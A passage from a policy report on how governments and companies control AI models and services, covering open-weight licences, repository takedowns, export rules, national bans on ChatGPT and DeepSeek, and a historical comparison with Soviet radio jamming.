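A licence can also forbid use in particular places. Meta's September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gave people domiciled in the European Union, and companies with their principal place of business there, no rights to the versions that can read images. They could still use finished products containing those versions. For example, a start-up in Lyon could not lawfully build such a product, but its staff could use one built by an American competitor.

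Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models forbids using the models or their outputs in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Both companies excluded places that had demanding rules on data or AI, not rival powers, so the clauses look designed to protect the developers from regulators.

No technical barrier enforces these clauses, and a copy of the weights downloaded in Boston works in Berlin. The developer would have to find out about the use and sue, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. A listed company with a legal department will probably comply anyway, since it has to answer questions from auditors and customers about the software it uses, but a student has little reason to read the licence.

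A developer that releases a model on permissive terms cannot easily tighten them later. Alibaba has published many Qwen models under the Apache licence, which irrevocably grants rights to anyone who complies with its conditions. Alibaba can set stricter terms for its next model, but people who have the earlier ones may keep using, modifying and sharing them.

### What a repository can remove

A repository can act faster than a court. If Hugging Face deletes a model's page, new visitors can't download the files from it, and programs that automatically fetch them from there stop working. Much of Hugging Face's traffic is automated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate download counts, particularly for small models. A deletion would therefore first affect ordinary software firms whose programs fetch the files from that page.

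Downloads are also concentrated. Of 2.96 million public model repositories (pages where people post models), 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to a summary of Hugging Face data by baeke.info (2026). That is about 44,000 pages, few enough for a company to review. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt most casual downloading of a model by removing its official page and the most popular copies.

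An open-weight model would remain available even if the original copy were deleted. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that repackaged copies of altered models persist in other accounts and repositories when the original disappears. The two large repositories, Hugging Face and ModelScope, also answer to different governments, so an American order to Hugging Face would not bind ModelScope, and Beijing cannot order Hugging Face to delete a Chinese model. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

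It still matters who owns Hugging Face. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that it would keep supporting open models from every developer without requiring anyone to use Nvidia chips. He resigned shortly before the chip rule came out in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

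The sale had not gone through by then. According to a Reuters report in Mint, *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The department is concerned about competition, but if one company can favour its own models on the site, a government may also find it easier to get unwelcome ones removed.

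Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points to another benefit for the buyer, which will learn which models are gaining popularity and which datasets customers download. That information could also help a government spot a model's spread early, but it does not show who later runs the model or for what purpose.

### Whose models people download

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. In the summer of 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads, and their lead has grown since.

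| Home of the developer | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

By these figures, Chinese models received about 62 per cent of the downloads added during that year. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts their share over the past year at 41 per cent, still the largest of any country, in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. His figure is probably lower because it covers downloads on the platform generally, while Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and many other specialised models.

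Chinese models also lead in derivatives, which are models made by retraining an existing one. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Lambert and Brand excluded versions that had only been compressed to run on a personal computer, so the figure is a fair guide to which models other developers choose to build on.

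These numbers do not measure access to frontier AI, because about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026 six small Qwen models were downloaded as many times as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. The figures also give the developer's country, not the downloader's, so they do not show how many copies went to any particular place.

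Private use is even harder to measure. If a company downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand of its own machines, the download count rises by only one. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends still hold, because the other usage data they examined show similar trends.

One such source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hosting companies. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. By mid-November Chinese models held the top four places on the whole marketplace, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. These figures exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they reflect the choices of cost-conscious programmers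 more than use across the whole economy.

### Delaying or withholding a release

A company can control weights most reliably before anyone outside it has them. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It published a small version in February and the full model in November. But in August, only six months after the small version came out, two graduate students released their own reconstruction of the full model.

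If a developer withholds a model, public access is delayed only until the developer releases it or someone else publishes an equally good one, whichever comes first. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months, but someone else published an equally good model after about six, so the delay was about six months. A developer can choose how long to withhold a model, but how soon an equally good one appears depends on its competitors.

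China's government has moved closer than the US government to controlling releases. Commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The draft catalogue that followed in October would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that exceeds 10²⁶ training operations or 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

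In practice, these thresholds cover very different numbers of models. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first, since the largest had used about a fifth as many operations. Only four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because it doesn't specify who must produce the rankings and it includes rankings by popularity and training efficiency. A developer can limit a model to 1.9 trillion weights, but it can hardly ensure that the model stays outside the top ten in every ranking.

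The draft exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights would remain exempt. The draft is less clear about the first publication of a new model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that "automatic authorization" may be available for open-sourced technologies. This suggests that officials see a first release as an export but intend to allow it. If so, the main effect would be to give Beijing a record of each major release and the option of withholding authorization later.

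The registration requirement is the one part of the system already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of any technology on the draft list, including when they license weights for use abroad, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The firm warns that the promised exemptions and easier procedures do not yet apply. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this space may refer to open releases.

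Like the American rules, the draft would restrict unpublished weights more tightly than published ones. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model over an API without a licence, but it would need one to install the model on a server in Singapore. Once the company had lawfully published the weights, anyone could install them there. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for published weights also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

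Some developers have already become more cautious about releasing models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights.

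The government's draft can't explain all of this. Z.AI's review came two months before the draft, and Transpacifica notes that Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. A company that has won users with free models may want to start charging for its best one. Columnist Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now.

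The US government has not restricted the publication of American or Chinese model weights. Officials have considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. According to Lawfare, proposals included making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions. In November the Treasury and the White House technology office were discussing a milder rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

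Liability for hosts would probably have the larger effect of the two, because a hosting company has an address, customers and assets, and most businesses that want a very large open model depend on a host. These businesses could switch to another model or rent their own chips, but either would take time and money. People who run a small model at home would not be affected.

### How far open models trail closed ones

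The value of withholding a model depends partly on how soon an open model matches it. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking the best open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first reached that score. If a closed model reached a score in January and an open one matched it in May, the lag is four months.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different method, at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it estimated four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. Tom's Hardware gives a similar range of three to six months.

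These figures measure the lag on the day an open model is released. If nobody releases a better open model for the next six months, a lag of four months grows to ten. The lag stays shorter than that because several Chinese developers release models at different times. If two or three of them stopped releasing their best models, the average lag would grow even if their laboratories kept pace.

Test scores also don't measure the cost of running a model. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model on the day of release still has to find the chips to run it, while a customer of a closed model can start at once. A user with no data centre and no hosting company willing to serve it therefore faces a longer lag in practice than the one measured by test scores.

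The lag limits how long a company such as Anthropic can protect anyone by vetting access. If Anthropic restricts a new hacking capability to selected defenders, they have roughly four to seven months before an open model makes a similar capability available to people Anthropic would not have approved. Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions could lengthen that period for cyber tasks, but they may not last, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further.

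### Restriction by one country

The case for restricting releases starts from their permanence, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses. There is already evidence of harmful misuse. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. On this view, a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it, because the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

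A duty to test open models before release does not require a ban on them. Tech Policy Press calls such a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Özcan and colleagues also look for an option between fully open and fully closed models. Under a testing duty, for instance, Z.AI could still have published GLM-5.3 after the review it carried out anyway.

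Opponents reply that one country's restriction only changes whose model people download. Just Security argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The download figures support this, since Chinese models already lead in downloads. Users who lost the next American release would have a substitute, often a stronger one.

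The argument is much weaker when China imposes the restrictions. Transpacifica says Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. If they stopped, T would depend on developers such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Users would probably welcome their models, since Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were downloaded about 17 to 20 times as often as expected for their size. But both models have far fewer weights than the largest Chinese ones, and their developers would have to decide to publish something stronger.

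An American restriction on open weights would therefore reduce American developers' influence but barely delay other countries. A Chinese restriction could leave a significant gap among the most capable open-weight models, and a joint restriction could last longer than either. The effect would be gradual. Rakuten could keep running its model built on DeepSeek V3 for as long as it had the chips, but it would have to find another base model for the next version.

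## What happens when a country blocks foreign AI services

Most of the controls so far restrict what a supplier lets out. A country that imports AI instead has to control a service that already reaches its citizens over the internet, and the provider may have no office or bank account there. The government can order the provider to change or stop the service, have app stores remove the app, make internet companies block the connection, ban the service on official devices, or require AI services to register before they open to the public.

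| Tool | Who carries it out | What they can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the provider | The provider | Accounts, stored data and apparent locations | Providers that refuse, and users who seem to be elsewhere |
| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google | Which country's store a customer uses | People who already have the app or use the website |
| Network blocking | Internet companies | The address a connection goes to | The same model at another address |
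| Ban on official devices | Each public employer | Software and traffic on its own machines | Private devices |
| Registration duty | A regulator | What applicants submit, and their test results | Services that never apply |

Network blocking reaches the most people but is the least precise. An internet service provider can see that a subscriber is connecting to a chatbot's website, but encryption normally hides whether she is asking for a recipe or uploading a patient's record, so the provider has to block both or neither. An AI company that cooperates can make narrower changes. For example, it can keep the service running but stop training on users' conversations.

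### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off its Italian users itself, so Italian internet companies did not have to block the service. OpenAI restored the service in late April, after responding to the regulator's concerns.

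Two economists saw that the suspension could show how much people depended on ChatGPT. Programmers on GitHub leave a public, timed record of their work, and the ban affected those in Italy but not their neighbours. The economists could therefore use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before)

Subtracting the neighbours' change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that, without the block, Italian activity would have changed as theirs did.

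Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results while the ban was still in force. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

That figure is based only on releases (finished versions of a program) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a usual level of about 2.4 per cent. Their total activity and code contributions showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. From the third working day, the effect on releases was no longer detectable.

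*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the economists' later version of the study, replaced this finding. It used data on over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output, but the chance that an Italian programmer closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about a third.

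Less experienced users, those with accounts created in 2017 or later, became more productive. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, though they acknowledge that the tool may only have distracted these users.

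A later study of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for novices. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. For novices, defined as the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

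Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effects on a project that develops over weeks, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because they got similar results using only the first week of the ban. The studies also differ in their comparison countries, their definition of a beginner and what they count as output, so the disagreement is unresolved. Together, the studies make a lasting collapse in output very unlikely, but they don't rule out a loss of several per cent.

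Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6 per cent more after ChatGPT returned than before the ban. But this activity had not fallen significantly during the ban, so the rise is hard to attribute to ChatGPT's return.

Some Italians immediately looked for ways around the ban. Google scales search interest so that the busiest day is 100. On the first working day of the ban, searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected based on other EU countries, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of one type of connection to the anonymity network Tor rose by 9 to 10 per cent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures show interest in evading the ban but do not measure how many people reached ChatGPT.

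Location-hiding tools also weaken one of the checks in the later study. Bonabi and colleagues assumed that few people would have adopted these tools in the first week of the ban, but searches for them peaked on that week's first working day. If many programmers kept access, both studies understate the effect that losing ChatGPT would have had. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on their networks, so the ban may have affected people more at work than at home.

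All this concerns a product that was then only four months old. GitHub Copilot, a more specialised coding assistant, stayed available throughout. By 2026, firms such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, relied on hosted models for their work. A sudden ban would probably disrupt such firms more today, although most programmers would have more alternatives.

The suspension had a data protection benefit that the productivity figures don't measure. OpenAI wanted to serve Italy and responded to the regulator within a month.

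### DeepSeek and the regulators

The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek, whose chatbot millions of people downloaded within days in January 2025. When the regulator questioned the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) found this reply entirely unsatisfactory, and on 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*.

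European law allows a data protection authority to ban processing by any company that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Enforcing the ban against DeepSeek is harder because it has no branch in the EU, as The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* points out, so there are no local staff to question or assets to seize. Apple and Google do have European offices, so it is more practical to enforce the ban through their app stores.

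South Korea had DeepSeek's app removed from app stores at 6 pm on 15 February, with the company's agreement. DeepSeek had acknowledged that it had not taken enough account of Korean privacy law. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the removal would stop the service from spreading through the app but would not restrict people who already had the app or used the website. The commission advised those users not to enter personal information.

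The analytics company Wiseapp had estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea in late January, and all of them could have kept using the app after the stores removed it. Download counts would make the removal look almost completely effective, because the stores no longer offered the app. Only figures for active use could show whether existing users had stopped, and even a fall might not be due to the removal, since interest in a much-publicised new app usually fades without any ban.

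The suspension gave the Korean regulator time to investigate. In April it concluded that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies abroad without proper consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had passed to one of them, Volcano, and appoint a representative in South Korea. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, it would have 60 days to report what it had done.

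DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations and published a privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that downloads resumed on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after they stopped. As with OpenAI in Italy, the regulator restored access in exchange for changes. It could read the new policy, but would find it much harder to confirm that a company in China had deleted the prompts.

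Germany tried to get DeepSeek removed from app stores without the company's agreement. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to meet the legal requirements for sending personal data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The law required the two companies to review the report but let them decide whether to remove the app.

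The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes app stores judge complicated data protection disputes, and that an app could become illegal in one EU country but remain acceptable in another. The objection is fair, since Apple cannot inspect DeepSeek's servers and has to take the regulator's findings largely on trust. But if the stores ignored such reports, a provider with no European office could disregard European law with few consequences.

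### Bans on official devices

A government has much more control over its own computers. Texas was the first American state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and New York and Virginia followed on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Australia also banned it from government devices and that South Korean ministries and police blocked it on their own computers. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* says that Belgium and Taiwan also forbid officials to use it, and that Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict its use.

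The US federal government went further in July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order that it published on 19 October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, and the order covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI firm DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Agencies seeking an exception must apply within 60 days and propose safeguards.

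The order's limits come from the law DHS used to issue it, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Under that law, DHS can issue such orders for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issue their own, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*. An order applies to private companies only as federal contractors or subcontractors. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that individuals may still download and run DeepSeek.

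China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke them. It said the order harmed Chinese firms and disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Reuters had reported in June that the administration had delayed putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

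### The app and the weights

Suppose a Treasury clerk wants help with a letter about a taxpayer. If he uses DeepSeek's own app, the letter goes to servers in China, where the state can demand it. If he uses the same model through an American hosting company, the letter goes to that company's servers. If the Treasury runs the model's weights on its own machines, the letter stays on those machines. Blocking DeepSeek's app and website prevents only the transfer to China.

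A measure against the app therefore controls where users' data goes, but not who has the model. The Italian order binds DeepSeek's two companies, but it does not stop a firm in Milan from downloading the published weights and offering a chatbot based on them. That firm would be responsible for its users' data, and the Italian regulator could inspect and fine it. Italians' data would be much better protected, even though they would be using the same Chinese model.

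DHS's order covers the weights as well as the app, but most of its stated reasons apply to the app. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* quotes the order's concerns about identifying users and sending their data to China, which are explicitly about "DeepSeek-hosted instances". The order also cites security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which an agency running the weights would not need.

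DHS also says that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses. Its published material argues this less fully, but the concern is reasonable. Training can make a model tend to write insecure code or give slanted answers on Chinese politics, and these tendencies persist wherever the weights are run. A host can test for them and retrain the model, but it can't be sure of finding a flaw that someone deliberately hid.

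The wider ban is harder to enforce. An agency can search its network for traffic to DeepSeek's servers, but a product built on the weights may never contact them. In that case the agency has to rely on what the supplier discloses, or recognise the model from technical traces, as outsiders did with Rakuten's model. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the challenge would be to make the requirements clear and technically enforceable.

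### China's registration rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

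The assessment covers the model's output and the provider's handling of data. A technical standard of February 2024 required providers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It also required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. Companies that built a public service on someone else's model had to use a registered one. A Chinese start-up could not meet that requirement with a chatbot that passed its customers' questions to Claude.

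By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered nationally. App stores help enforce the rules, and Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store about two weeks before the rules took effect. Beijing requires registration, and OpenAI and Anthropic exclude users in China, so removing only one of these barriers would not make ChatGPT or Claude legally available there.

China's generative AI rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so the registration duty does not apply when a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in her employer's software. Other Chinese rules on access to foreign websites may still apply to her, but the survival of the reseller market suggests that the authorities enforce them loosely.

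### What each tool is good for

The best tool depends on why a government wants to restrict a service. For data protection, a temporary suspension with clear conditions has the best record, since OpenAI and DeepSeek both made changes to regain access. This works only if the provider wants the market enough to comply. If it doesn't, a regulator can have the service blocked to stop future transfers, but it cannot recover data already transferred.

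Banning foreign AI services on government devices protects the government's most sensitive data while still letting the public use those services, and agencies can discipline staff who ignore the ban. Such a ban does much less to protect data held by private hospitals and power companies, which may be just as sensitive.

Censorship requires far more, because a censor objects to a forbidden answer no matter who reads it. The government has to block unregistered foreign services at the network level and make domestic services register so that it can control their answers. Even then, open weights leave a gap, because someone can run a small model on a laptop with no connection to block. The gap is small as long as most people prefer the convenience of a public chatbot, whose operator has to register.

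Blocking helps domestic industry only if local companies can take over the customers. Italy's four-week block was too short for anyone to build a rival to ChatGPT, and a small country that blocked American services permanently might only move its users to Chinese ones. China had a huge market and capable companies, which had room to grow without American chatbots. Those companies also benefit from China's loose policing of developers, which lets them keep learning from American models while the block spares them from competing with ChatGPT for the public at home.

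## How states tried to keep out foreign broadcasts, recordings and websites

Governments were blocking foreign material long before chatbots existed. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio for forty years, and police across the Soviet bloc searched for hand-copied books and tapes. North Korea now controls which files its citizens' phones will open, and China filters its connections to the rest of the internet. People have evaded all of these controls, though far more people have evaded some than others.

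### Jamming Western radio

Engineers jam a broadcast by transmitting noise on the same frequency. A radio picks up both signals, and the noise drowns out the words if it is strong enough where the listener is. Soviet jammers used electronic noise, distorted programmes from a Moscow station and, from 1976, a tape that mixed the voices of two announcers, according to *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006).

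Western stations reached the Soviet Union on short wave, which bounces off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. A transmitter in Spain could reach Moscow with a single bounce over Poland. The Soviet state could not close these transmitters, and no Soviet company carried the signal, so the state had to interfere with the signal near the listener.

It built two kinds of jammer. Long-range jammers, with 50 to 500 kilowatts of power, bounced noise off the ionosphere onto regions 500 to 3,000 kilometres away. Local jammers had only 1 to 20 kilowatts and reached about 30 kilometres, but were much harder to hear through because they were so close to the listener.

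The long-range jammers covered a larger area but were unreliable, because the ionosphere reflects different frequencies at different hours. Around dusk, a programme from the west could arrive on a frequency that a jammer further east, where it was already dark, could not use. Pleikys says Western broadcasters took advantage of this for years.

Ligachev and Chebrikov (1986), two members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, described the whole jamming system in a secret paper that September, *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming*. They counted 13 long-range centres, which covered about 30 per cent of the country, and local centres in 81 cities. The quality of local jamming fell sharply more than 30 kilometres from those cities. They estimated that 100 to 130 million people lived in the regions covered, "with varying effectiveness". The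 Soviet Union had about 280 million people, so even on the higher estimate more than half of them lived where the state hardly jammed broadcasts.

Each local zone had a radius of 30 kilometres and an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, so the 81 zones together covered roughly 1 per cent of Soviet territory. Putting the transmitters in cities was sensible, since one in Leningrad could block foreign news for millions of people, while the same transmitter in farmland would affect only a few villages. But some city residents in Czechoslovakia listened at their country cottages, according to RFE/RL's *How Listeners Thwarted Radio Jamming in Czechoslovakia*.

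Jamming had large gaps even in the cities. In 1982 the communications minister of Soviet Ukraine reported that he had 307 transmitters, 72 of them in Kyiv, and that 16 of the republic's 25 regions had no local jammers. He would have needed three times as many transmitters to cover the remaining regional capitals and large towns. His report, which appears in the Lviv Center's *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations*, lists 151 frequencies for the Voice of America alone.

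In April 1959 the KGB tested reception in 13 cities, their suburbs and a number of smaller towns, and could hear the Voice of America in most of these places. According to its report *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959), the BBC reached the suburbs of Kyiv on 11 frequencies during one half-hour in the morning.

### What jamming cost

Most estimates of the cost of jamming come from Western sources. In Time's *The Propaganda Sweepstakes*, published in the early 1980s, an official of Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station, said the Soviets spent as much as $200 million a year on jamming, more than twice his station's budget. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* reported British experts' estimate of $1.2 billion, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts. Neither article explains how its figure was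 calculated, and the sixfold gap suggests much guesswork.

Poland's communist government gave the most extreme ratio of jamming costs to broadcasting costs. After it stopped jamming in 1956, it announced that it had spent over a hundred dollars on jamming for every dollar the Voice of America spent on programmes in Polish, according to Popular Electronics' *Russian Jamming* (1959). The government may have exaggerated, since it wanted to justify its decision to stop.

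Jamming very probably cost more than broadcasting, though the exact sums are uncertain. A broadcaster could cover a large part of the country with one transmitter, while the jammers had to block every frequency in every city. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a report on a 2004 conference, gives about 3,000 jamming transmitters against some 150 Western ones. Pleikys counts at least 1,600 jamming transmitters in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria when jamming ended in 1988, which would still be more than ten for each Western transmitter.

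Jamming also affected Soviet citizens who had no interest in foreign radio. A Lithuanian radio engineer told Pleikys that the jammers interfered with domestic television and radio and could even be heard through record players.

In September 1959 the Soviet leadership also began a narrower and cheaper approach, jamming only the Voice of America items it considered hostile. At first it jammed 3 to 5 per cent of the programming, but by May 1960, as relations with Washington worsened, it was jamming 75 to 95 per cent.

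In July 1960 the Soviet Communist Party's propaganda department examined why people listened to foreign stations and put much of the blame on Soviet radio. Moscow's evening news reached Chita, in Siberia, at one in the morning, while the Voice of America broadcast there at ten at night. Up to 20 million Soviet sets could receive foreign stations, and war veterans with the skills charged 250 roubles to add short-wave bands to sets that lacked them. The CPSU Central Committee's *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960) included more frequent news for the eastern regions and more popular programmes during the foreign broadcasts.

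### Counting an audience from abroad

Radio Liberty, the American-funded station for the Soviet Union, could not poll listeners inside the country, so its researchers interviewed Soviet citizens travelling abroad. They collected more than 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990. Eugene Parta, who directed this work for many years, describes the approach as second-best in the Hoover Institution's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*.

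The Soviet state chose who could travel, so the travellers were not a random sample of the population. To correct for this, the researchers used a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project the travellers' answers onto the whole adult population. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 per cent of urban graduates listen every week and 10 per cent of everyone else does. If urban graduates are half of the travellers but only a tenth of the population, a plain average of the travellers' answers gives 25 per cent, while the right answer is 13 per cent (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10).

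Weighting corrects for education or place of residence, which the researchers could ask about, but not for differences between graduates whom the authorities trusted to visit Paris and those they did not. The trusted graduates may have listened less than other graduates, or been more afraid to admit listening.

With this correction, Parta estimated that Western stations reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week during most of the 1980s. The estimate for 1989 was over 50 million people a week and about 25 million a day. The Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* reports these figures and compares them with surveys conducted inside Russia after 1991. Those surveys suggest that 30 to 40 per cent of adults had listened at some time during the Cold War, which is reasonably consistent with Parta's estimates.

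Parta's employer, Radio Liberty, had an interest in a large audience, and *Under the Radar* (Parta, 2022) recounts that the station used the figures to defend itself against critics in Congress. But Soviet sociologists, whose superiors would have preferred a small audience, concluded in the 1970s that more than half of city dwellers listened to foreign radio fairly regularly. In Poland, official pollsters in the 1980s revised down their figures for Radio Free Europe before reporting them to the party. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the broadcasts clearly reached tens of millions of people.

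It is harder to say how many more would have listened without the jamming. After the Soviet Union resumed jamming the main government stations in August 1980, 51 per cent of the listeners in one of Parta's studies said they tuned in less often, and they also listened for shorter periods. The weekly audience had recovered by 1984, but weekly reach alone misses most of jamming's effect, because a person who listened for ten minutes a week counted the same as one who listened every night.

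The end of jamming gives a second measure of its effect. Radio Liberty's weekly reach rose from 10 per cent in 1988, when the state still jammed it, to 16.8 per cent in the second half of 1989. If the end of jamming caused the whole increase, jamming had been keeping away about 40 per cent of the station's potential audience. The largest increases came in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest, which supports that explanation. But much else had changed by 1989, including the appetite for political news, so the effect of jamming could have been smaller.

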